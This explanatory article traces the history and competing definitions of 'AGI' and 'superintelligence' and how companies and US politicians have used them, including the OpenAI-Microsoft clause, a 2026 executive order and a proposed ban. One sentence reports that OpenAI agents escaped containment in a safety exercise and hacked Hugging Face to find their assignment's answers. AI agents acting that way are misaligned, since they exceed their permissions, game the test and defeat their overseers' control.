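# Whether AGI and Superintelligence Are the Right Names for the AI Industry's Goals

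## What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across most kinds of intellectual or economic work. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. AI companies use both terms for what they want to build. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, states its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and researchers at Google DeepMind have written several papers on how to judge how far away AGI is.

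People disagree about whether "AGI" and "superintelligence" are good names. Some critics think that talk of a future mind draws attention away from machines that already compete with people for digital work, meaning paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer. Supporters think that general capability (the ability to do a wide and open-ended range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones) is what matters most about AI, and that the names describe it correctly. People disagree partly because the words have had several meanings since researchers first set out to build thinking machines.

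### From Dartmouth to AGI

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for funding for a two-month, ten-man summer study at Dartmouth College. The Oxford English Dictionary credits their application with the first use of "artificial intelligence", according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The college's own account, *The Research Conference Where AI Began*, calls the 1956 meeting the birth of the field.

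The founders were already after something general. The problem proved hard, and in the 1970s and 1980s mainstream researchers moved to domain-specific problems, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated 2026), an online introduction by the AGI researcher Pei Wang. The chess computer Deep Blue is a famous product of this "narrow" AI.

The earliest known use of the full phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland about how new technology could upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for a human intelligence in nearly any phase of industry or war. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people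 in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying a plane or planning a battle, and manufacturers could copy them without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling.

The people who spread the term had not read Gubrud. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, admits to not loving it. No real intelligence is totally general, and nobody quite knows what "intelligence" means. But the phrase had a link to "AI" and to what psychologists call the g factor, the statistical tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. The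 rival term "strong AI" implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already given it another meaning. (Dates vary a little. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, put the suggestion in 2001 and the book in 2007. Goertzel remembers 2002 and 2005.)

In the book, AGI meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones their makers had not foreseen. The definition does not use a human benchmark or mention jobs. Its users also did not expect a machine that could solve everything. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience".

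Wang writes that many in this small community saw AGI as the original "AI" with a G added to distinguish it from problem-specific work. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, conferences began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, described the term as "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, because it sorted colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those teaching computers to play games. Some of the game-playing work later helped advance the whole field.

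Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the word to machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, and treats human-level AI as a milestone on the way there. The AGI pioneers also expected to reach superintelligence. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), or when they want to ask whether a machine is conscious.

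### Three families of definition

Current definitions of AGI fall roughly into cognitive, economic and graded ones, and they differ in what they count.

A cognitive definition of AGI compares a machine's mental abilities with a person's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. The paper bases its measurements on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests. It splits intelligence into ten abilities, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each counts for 10 percent of the total score, and 100 percent signifies AGI. In October 2025, GPT-4 (released in 2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (released in 2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks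 for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Both models are old now, but GPT-5's scores illustrate jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability.

If scores for the ten abilities are added up, a system with perfect marks in nine and no long-term memory storage at all would score 90 percent, even though it could not remember the next day what someone had taught it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that in people, an extreme deficit in any one domain typically causes serious impairment overall, and argues that the same principle ought to apply to machines. Burnell and colleagues also list ten mental faculties, but instead of giving a single number, they propose to plot a system on each faculty separately against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.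 They expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that their score does not directly predict automation.

Economic definitions are based on the work machines can do. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The best-known economic definition is OpenAI's. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summarized this as wanting to make machines smarter than people. That is a different goal, though OpenAI has encouraged the reading.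 *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restated the mission without a definition.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper, approves of the Charter wording for focusing on what a machine achieves rather than how it works, but raises two objections. Some abilities that people count as intelligence, such as emotional skill, have no clear price. A test based on economic value also seems to require that somebody deploy the system, so a law or a public outcry could keep a fully capable machine from counting as AGI. The paper prefers to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

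OpenAI's wording also leaves out cost. A machine can out-compete a worker without outperforming anyone if it delivers an acceptable result at a lower total cost.

A deeper problem with the phrase "most economically valuable work" is that its meaning depends on which economy is used as the measure. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of what those people did. By the standard of that older economy, farm machinery outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but nobody thinks a combine harvester is close to AGI. People moved into other occupations, food got cheaper, and farming shrank to a small part of the economy.

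The Charter definition could refer to the mix of work that exists today or to the mix after the economy has adjusted to AI. On the first reading, AI could meet the definition by taking over more than half of today's tasks, perhaps over fifty years of ordinary software development. People could move on to new tasks, as they did after the tractor, and employment could stay high throughout. On the second reading, AI would have to do most of the valuable work even after people have had the chance to move to other tasks, which no earlier machine has done. Wages would then make up far less than half of national income.

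The second reading looks closer to what people imagine when they hear "AGI", but price changes can make it misleading. If AI did all office work for next to nothing while human manual labor stayed scarce and expensive, most economic value at the new prices might come from manual work, and AI would fail the test despite having taken over every desk job in the world. Farm machinery's small share of the modern economy similarly understates how much the machines changed. The OpenAI Charter does not specify which year's prices to use, so a verdict on whether AGI has arrived can depend on that choice.

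Graded definitions replace the finish line with a scale. Morris and colleagues sort systems on a grid. One side of it is performance, or how well a system does against people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, which takes only two values: narrow, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. These are the AI levels with some of the examples they gave in September 2023:

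| Level | Performance on most tasks in scope | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
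| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this cell is ASI) |

Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" fits most earlier ideas of AGI, and they place the threshold in OpenAI's Charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional". Their threshold for ASI is somewhat lower than Bostrom's for superintelligence, because a system that narrowly beat every human at most cognitive tasks would qualify, whereas Bostrom requires a large margin. They also grade autonomy on a separate scale, because an owner may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. OpenAI instead includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

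Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks their grid covers or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share will be very high and probably below 100 percent. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse, and their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports this criticism.

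Still, the grid separates performance from generality, which everyday talk about AGI tends to merge. A pocket calculator, as Musser points out, is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues do not count a calculator as AI, but AlphaFold is a similar example, since it predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist and does nothing else. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. Much of the argument about whether AGI has already arrived is about these two axes. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that it had, because language models could do an open-ended range of things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues replied that a model's generality does not yet count if it is unreliable at writing code or doing mathematics.

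### What it means for a word to obscure something

Framing is choosing words in a way that affects what people notice or overlook about a thing. It can obscure something even when every statement is true. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that some of the scientists at Dartmouth in 1956 wanted to call their work "complex information processing". The magazine suggests that if that name had been adopted, people might be slower to see machines as human or to fear an AI apocalypse. This is a guess, and a duller name might also have made people slower to notice how capable the machines were becoming.

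To show that "AGI" obscures something, a critic has to name a real and important feature of AI, then show that people who think in terms of AGI give it less attention than they otherwise would. The second step is much harder. Critics make three separate charges against the word, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One objection to the term AGI is that it is vague. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, under several definitions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under DeepMind's levels, the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the approach of the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Under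 the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without data on how far machines had replaced labor. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so this is a fair illustration rather than a measurement. The sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) range from reliability comparable to a human's to beating the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is close to superintelligence. A defender of the term can answer that people manage to use "adult" and "recession" even though those words lack precise boundaries too.

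Another criticism is that the term AGI directs attention to the wrong thing. A more precise definition would not answer it, since a company could adopt an exact AGI score and still be tracking something that matters little to workers or governments. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that a continued focus on imminent AGI could obscure the effects AI is having now. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that generality alone does not enable a technology to change a whole society; it must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. People who regard general capability as the decisive threshold reject this criticism. It is also hard to combine with the charge that AGI is vague. If the term has no settled meaning, a critic who makes both charges has to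 say which meaning directs attention to the wrong thing.

The last charge, that people use the word to mislead, is more about the speakers than the word. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who denies that general intelligence exists at all, told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also decides when someone can announce its arrival, and that such an announcement moves company valuations and can trigger or delay regulation. According to Musser, OpenAI has already said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model of September 2026. A speaker's interest in the answer does not make it false, as Aguilera Briones concedes, but it does make the speaker a poor judge. To prove deception, critics would need evidence of what the companies believed when they spoke, and of whether they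 told investors, regulators and the public the same thing.

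## How companies and governments have used the two words

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the terms gave it rights only to technology that OpenAI built before AGI. The two companies dropped that condition in April 2026. By then several AI companies had named superintelligence as their goal. In September 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", and that same month two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

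### The AGI clause

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed far more money than donors would give. Microsoft could supply the money but would expect to profit from the technology, while OpenAI had committed in its Charter to AGI that benefits everyone. They compromised by letting Microsoft commercialize whatever came before AGI and keeping AGI itself under the nonprofit's control.

According to OpenAI's website, its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not extend to a system the board had classified as AGI. Microsoft had no vote on the board. It would keep the older models it had licensed but lose access to the new technology and any right to revenue from it, according to a 2025 report in Wired. This would have been a serious loss, because by 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and was building OpenAI's models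 into its search engine, office software and cloud business.

In 2023 the companies added a profit test for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under the agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The figure came from OpenAI's corporate structure at the time, which capped what investors could earn, and not from a theory of intelligence or the Charter's comparison between machines and human workers. A hugely popular product with a narrow use could in principle have passed the test, while a system that did brilliant science at a loss would have failed.

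The companies never published the full contract, and press accounts differ on how the profit test affected the board's original power to declare AGI. The Information reported that the profit test set the bar for AGI. Wired reported that the board could still declare AGI by itself under the Charter definition, and that the profit test was a separate route that needed Microsoft's agreement. If Wired was right, the $100 billion figure gave Microsoft much less protection than the headlines suggested. The word "capable" also left room for dispute, since OpenAI would not have had to earn the money first.

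The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) and Microsoft took a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI without OpenAI, which it had not been free to do before.

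So after October 2025 a declaration of AGI could no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best models. It could still end the revenue share, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the definition they would apply. Six months later the companies revised their agreement again and removed the clause, under which OpenAI had never declared AGI.

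### Companies adopt "superintelligence"

OpenAI used "superintelligence" to describe a danger before companies used it to describe a product. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, then dissolved the team in May 2024. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the team with Jan Leike, started Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was a safe superintelligence. That month Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders to expect a superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years, but he did not explain how anyone would measure that.

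In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. By June 2025 he was describing OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company".

Meta went further and named a division after superintelligence. At the end of June 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, brought the company's AI work together in the new Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. A month later, Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, a system that would know its users well and help them with their own goals. He contrasted this with the plans of others in the industry, who he said wanted to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work and then support people from its output. The letter described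 what the technology would do for its users but gave no test for when Meta would have built it.

Microsoft followed in November 2025, nine days after its new agreement with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, announced a superintelligence team and a goal called "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that are aimed at particular problems, tend to be domain-specific, and are kept within limits. Microsoft had already used the phrase "medical superintelligence" that summer for a system that diagnoses difficult cases.

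A machine that only diagnoses disease is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, however good it is, and it would count as narrow on the grid of Morris and colleagues. Within about 18 months, companies used "superintelligence" for an all-purpose mind, a personal assistant and a medical tool.

People who wanted to stop the technology also used the word "superintelligence". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories used the word roughly as Bostrom did, for systems that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

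### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Some executives instead announced that AGI was already here. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." He reasoned that the company would not have to last. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction) might make a simple app that billions of people briefly paid a little money for. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. This is a fairly weak sense of AGI, and it would not meet most of the definitions discussed so far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models do not reason reliably, is among those who object to such declarations.

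When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The briefing ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), quoting the technology site The New Stack, recounts that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

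Other reports of the day make the claim sound firmer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays a Washington Post report in which Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, then added, "I think we're there." Constantin cites OpenAI's looser definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans", rather than the Charter's, which would have required some evidence about work.

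Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" only days before, according to Axios's coverage of the launch. Within a week, then, OpenAI's leaders had told the public that the term did not matter and that AGI had probably arrived. The two executives did not strictly contradict each other, since someone can think a term is mere marketing and also think that it applies. Siegler adds that Altman and Brockman both said people might look back on Astra as the start of AGI, which is hard to check now because it is a prediction about later opinion.

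Before October 2025, Microsoft could have lost its access to the new model if OpenAI's board had formally made a statement like Brockman's. In the six months after that, an expert panel would have had to examine the statement. In September 2026, neither OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft nor government review depended on it. Brockman said that US officials had looked at Astra before its release and asked for no changes, but, as Constantin points out, that review was voluntary and expressly not a form of approval. OpenAI did restrict Astra, for example by blocking its most advanced hacking abilities, because of a specific finding that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

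### Executive Order 14434

Less than three weeks later, on September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and that US documents would use "super intelligence" from then on. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, used the new term at the UN Security Council the next day.

On September 29, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms in any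 applicable setting.

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order in full, including its justification for the new name. The order opens by crediting American scientists with naming the field seventy years ago, then argues that their name no longer fits. According to the order, current frontier systems "far exceed" what people imagined when the term "Artificial Intelligence" first came into use, and they amplify human ingenuity where earlier systems only imitated or automated parts of it. A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, also says that "artificial intelligence" wrongly implies imitation or automation. The administration therefore had an official reason to avoid a name that suggests replacing human work.

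Hindustan Times gave another motive, reporting that Trump wanted to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI at a time when many Americans blamed it for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. The newspaper cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The order does not mention public opinion, and the newspaper names no official as its source for the motive. Trump's remarks give it some support, though, because he told the UN that the new name "sounds much better". He also called it "much more accurate", which is compatible with wanting a more appealing name.

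The order changes much less than its title suggests. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes it as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* reproduces, covers machine-based systems that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. The systems must also take in information about their environment and use automated analysis to turn it into models.

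The federal order's description of "Super Intelligence" fits both a program that recommends films and GPT-6 Astra fairly well. It therefore includes no threshold, meaning a level of capability beyond which effects change in kind and not only in degree. Under the order, an agency can apply the term to an ordinary fraud detector, although researchers reserve it for a machine that nobody has built.

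Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) tells the law firm's clients that little will change for them soon, noting that the order amends no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. It advises companies to consider their wording in proposals and filings, because agencies have undertaken not to acknowledge the old terms, but to keep those terms when citing existing laws and contracts. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns that the federal vocabulary may gradually drift away from state laws, industry standards and companies' own compliance programs, all of which still refer to AI.

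The companies went along with the new name. On the day of the order, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord covers models that companies are training and deploying now. The signatories volunteered to monitor what their models can do, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that monitoring, and to have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process.

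Trump then went well beyond the text of the order. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On October 8 he posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses the old name to be "THE ENEMY", but he didn't mention a penalty.

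The part of the order that could have legal effects gave Kratsios 60 days to draft legislative language for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities described in the order's opening section, and to work out whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. Only Congress can change the statutory definition. The task is awkward because the opening section praises frontier systems, while the current definition includes much simpler ones. Replacing the current definition with one limited to frontier systems would take ordinary software out of every law that relies on the present wording, but a definition that kept ordinary software in would not reflect the abilities described in the opening section.

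The 60 days ended on November 28. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and it is unclear whether Kratsios delivered one. The same day, Trump criticized a Fox News journalist, Shannon Bream, for saying "artificial intelligence", and wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory", meaning "super intelligence". *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presents this as a rule for the whole country, but Trump did not say in the post who would have to comply. The SEC regulates securities markets and what public companies tell investors, and has no general power over how journalists talk.

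### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, the day of the Astra launch, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to make superintelligence a crime. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders pointed to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their assignment. The lawmakers unveiled the bill on September 23, one day after Trump told the UN that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence".

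The bill's sponsors changed its definition of superintelligence between the two dates. The earlier wording is in a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later wording is in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The table compares both with Bostrom's definition and the executive order.

| Definition | What counts as superintelligence | Is it enough to equal people? |
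|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest | No |
| Sanders and Casar, September 3 | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Yes |
| Sponsors' wording, September 23 | Exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | No |
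| Executive Order 14434, September 29 | Everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence | Yes, and much less is enough |

Most definitions of AGI include any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the first version of the ban would have covered AGI under another name. It also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. This version came on the same day that OpenAI's president said AGI had probably arrived. The later version requires a system to exceed people, but not by the wide margin that Bostrom requires. The sponsors' wording also does not make clear whether "human" performance means that of a typical adult or the best expert, and AI could reach those two levels years apart.

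The other half of the definition depends on how much harm a system could do. It involves no comparison with human minds, so an AI system poor at many intellectual tasks could still be banned if it could plan and carry out the overthrow of the federal government. The bill also targets warning signs short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these "precursor characteristics" as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

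A separate provision would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the bill defines by the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion, the same figure the European Union's AI Act uses to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the bill's threshold every year. Computation is much easier to check than intelligence because a company can count the operations, but it is only a rough guide to what a system can do. The threshold is also low by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would therefore apply to today's leading models whether or not anyone thinks they are close to superintelligence.

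According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems covered by the pause while it lasted, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

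Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

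In his UN speech that week, Trump used "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Casar, who used the term for a particular kind of future system, responded that AI superintelligence could kill "countless numbers of people" and that Trump wanted to encourage it. The two men did disagree about policy, since Trump opposes a pause on advanced AI, but their different uses of the term made it sound as though he had endorsed the exact thing the bill would ban.

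Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee, and neither has become law. The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections, and that the party's AI agenda is still unclear. If the bills have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, has called for the pause and the ban to top the Democratic agenda from the first day.

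## The view that the words hide an effort to replace human workers

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Obsolete* (2026) that the AI industry is trying to make human workers unnecessary, and that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" makes this harder to notice. The phrase suggests a new kind of mind that might think as people do. Lovely objects that it focuses attention on what the machine "might be", when people should ask what it might do.

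### The Obsoleting Machine

Lovely would rather describe what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to build as a machine that produces labor. Earlier machines made products or helped people provide services. A loom makes cloth, but somebody has to run it, choose the pattern and find buyers. Owners have replaced some labor with capital in this way for centuries, but only up to a point, because people take years to raise and educate and need food and shelter throughout. A machine that produced labor would remove that limit, so an owner could buy more bookkeeping without finding another bookkeeper.

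*In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from the first chapter of Lovely's book, defines the "Obsoleting Machine" as one that would join a team indefinitely, do the job from end to end and make traditional employment unnecessary, except where customers prefer a human touch or the law protects the job. Lovely calls the effort to build it the "Obsoleting Project".

Lovely says that no such machine exists. Writing before the release of GPT-6 Astra, he compared the best models to a consultant whom a company can hire only once. Each consultant reads up on what earlier ones did, does a finite amount of work and is replaced by a new one. Self-driving cars and AI customer service agents still need some human help, and Lovely thinks the difference between automating 99.9 percent of a process and all of it can be vast. He does not commit to a date or a method for building a machine that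 could close that gap. If today's training methods can't produce one, he expects the companies to spend their much larger budgets on finding another way.

He accepts the older term, "artificial intelligence", which he writes accurately describes what the founders at Dartmouth hoped to build. He adds that it names a more coherent subject now that a single approach, deep learning, drives progress in nearly every part of the field. He objects to "AGI" because he thinks people have abused the term until it is no longer useful, and because it leads people to watch for AI that thinks like a human. He proposes asking instead what AI can do and how quickly that is changing.

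The complaint that the term AGI hides an effort to replace workers fits some definitions much better than others. It fits the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores a machine on memory and reasoning, but not the OpenAI Charter, which already compares machines with people by the work they do. The Charter sentence that Lovely quotes is his best evidence of what the industry wants, but it is also a counterexample to his complaint.

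He could answer that few people who hear "AGI" have read the Charter, and that a vaguer version reaches them. The *Los Angeles Times* article *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), about how AI companies plan to raise money, defined AGI as a computer system "smarter than humans at all cognitive work". That definition keeps the word "work" but compares intelligence, so it would not lead a reader to think about payrolls.

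### What the industry wants and what AI already does

Lovely's claim is about the industry's eventual goal. Other critics say that AI is already out-competing people in digital work while the public waits for AGI. Waging Nonviolence (2026), an activist publication, says there is "absolutely no doubt" that corporations are now using AI to cut costs and replace workers. These claims are often conflated, but either could be true without the other. Companies could aim to replace all workers and fail, or plan only to sell software and still sell enough of it to put people out of work.

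Claims about companies' goals need evidence of what they say, plan and pay for, while claims about the present need measurements of tasks, jobs and wages. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) uses separate variables for the share of tasks AI could do and the share firms have actually handed over to it. In its model, the share AI could do rises with capability A as 1 − e^(−βA), quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches 100 percent. The cost of replacing one unit of labor falls as capability rises, following m₀e^(−γA), where m₀ is the starting cost. Once that cost drops to the level of the wage, firms have a reason to speed up replacement, and the share of tasks handed over moves gradually toward the share AI could do.

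A simple case shows why the timing matters. Suppose that replacing a worker with AI costs twice the wage at the start, and that β and γ are equal. The cost reaches the wage when e^(−γA) has fallen to one half, and at that moment AI can do half of all tasks. From then on, firms would save money by replacing people across half of the economy's tasks, even though the other half remained beyond the machines. The numbers are only an illustration, but any system that gets cheap before it gets general will out-compete people before it meets a demanding definition of AGI. (Song also predicts that near-complete replacement would push profits toward zero. That result depends on the Marxian premise that only human labor creates new value, which most economists reject. The separation of the two shares does not depend on it.)

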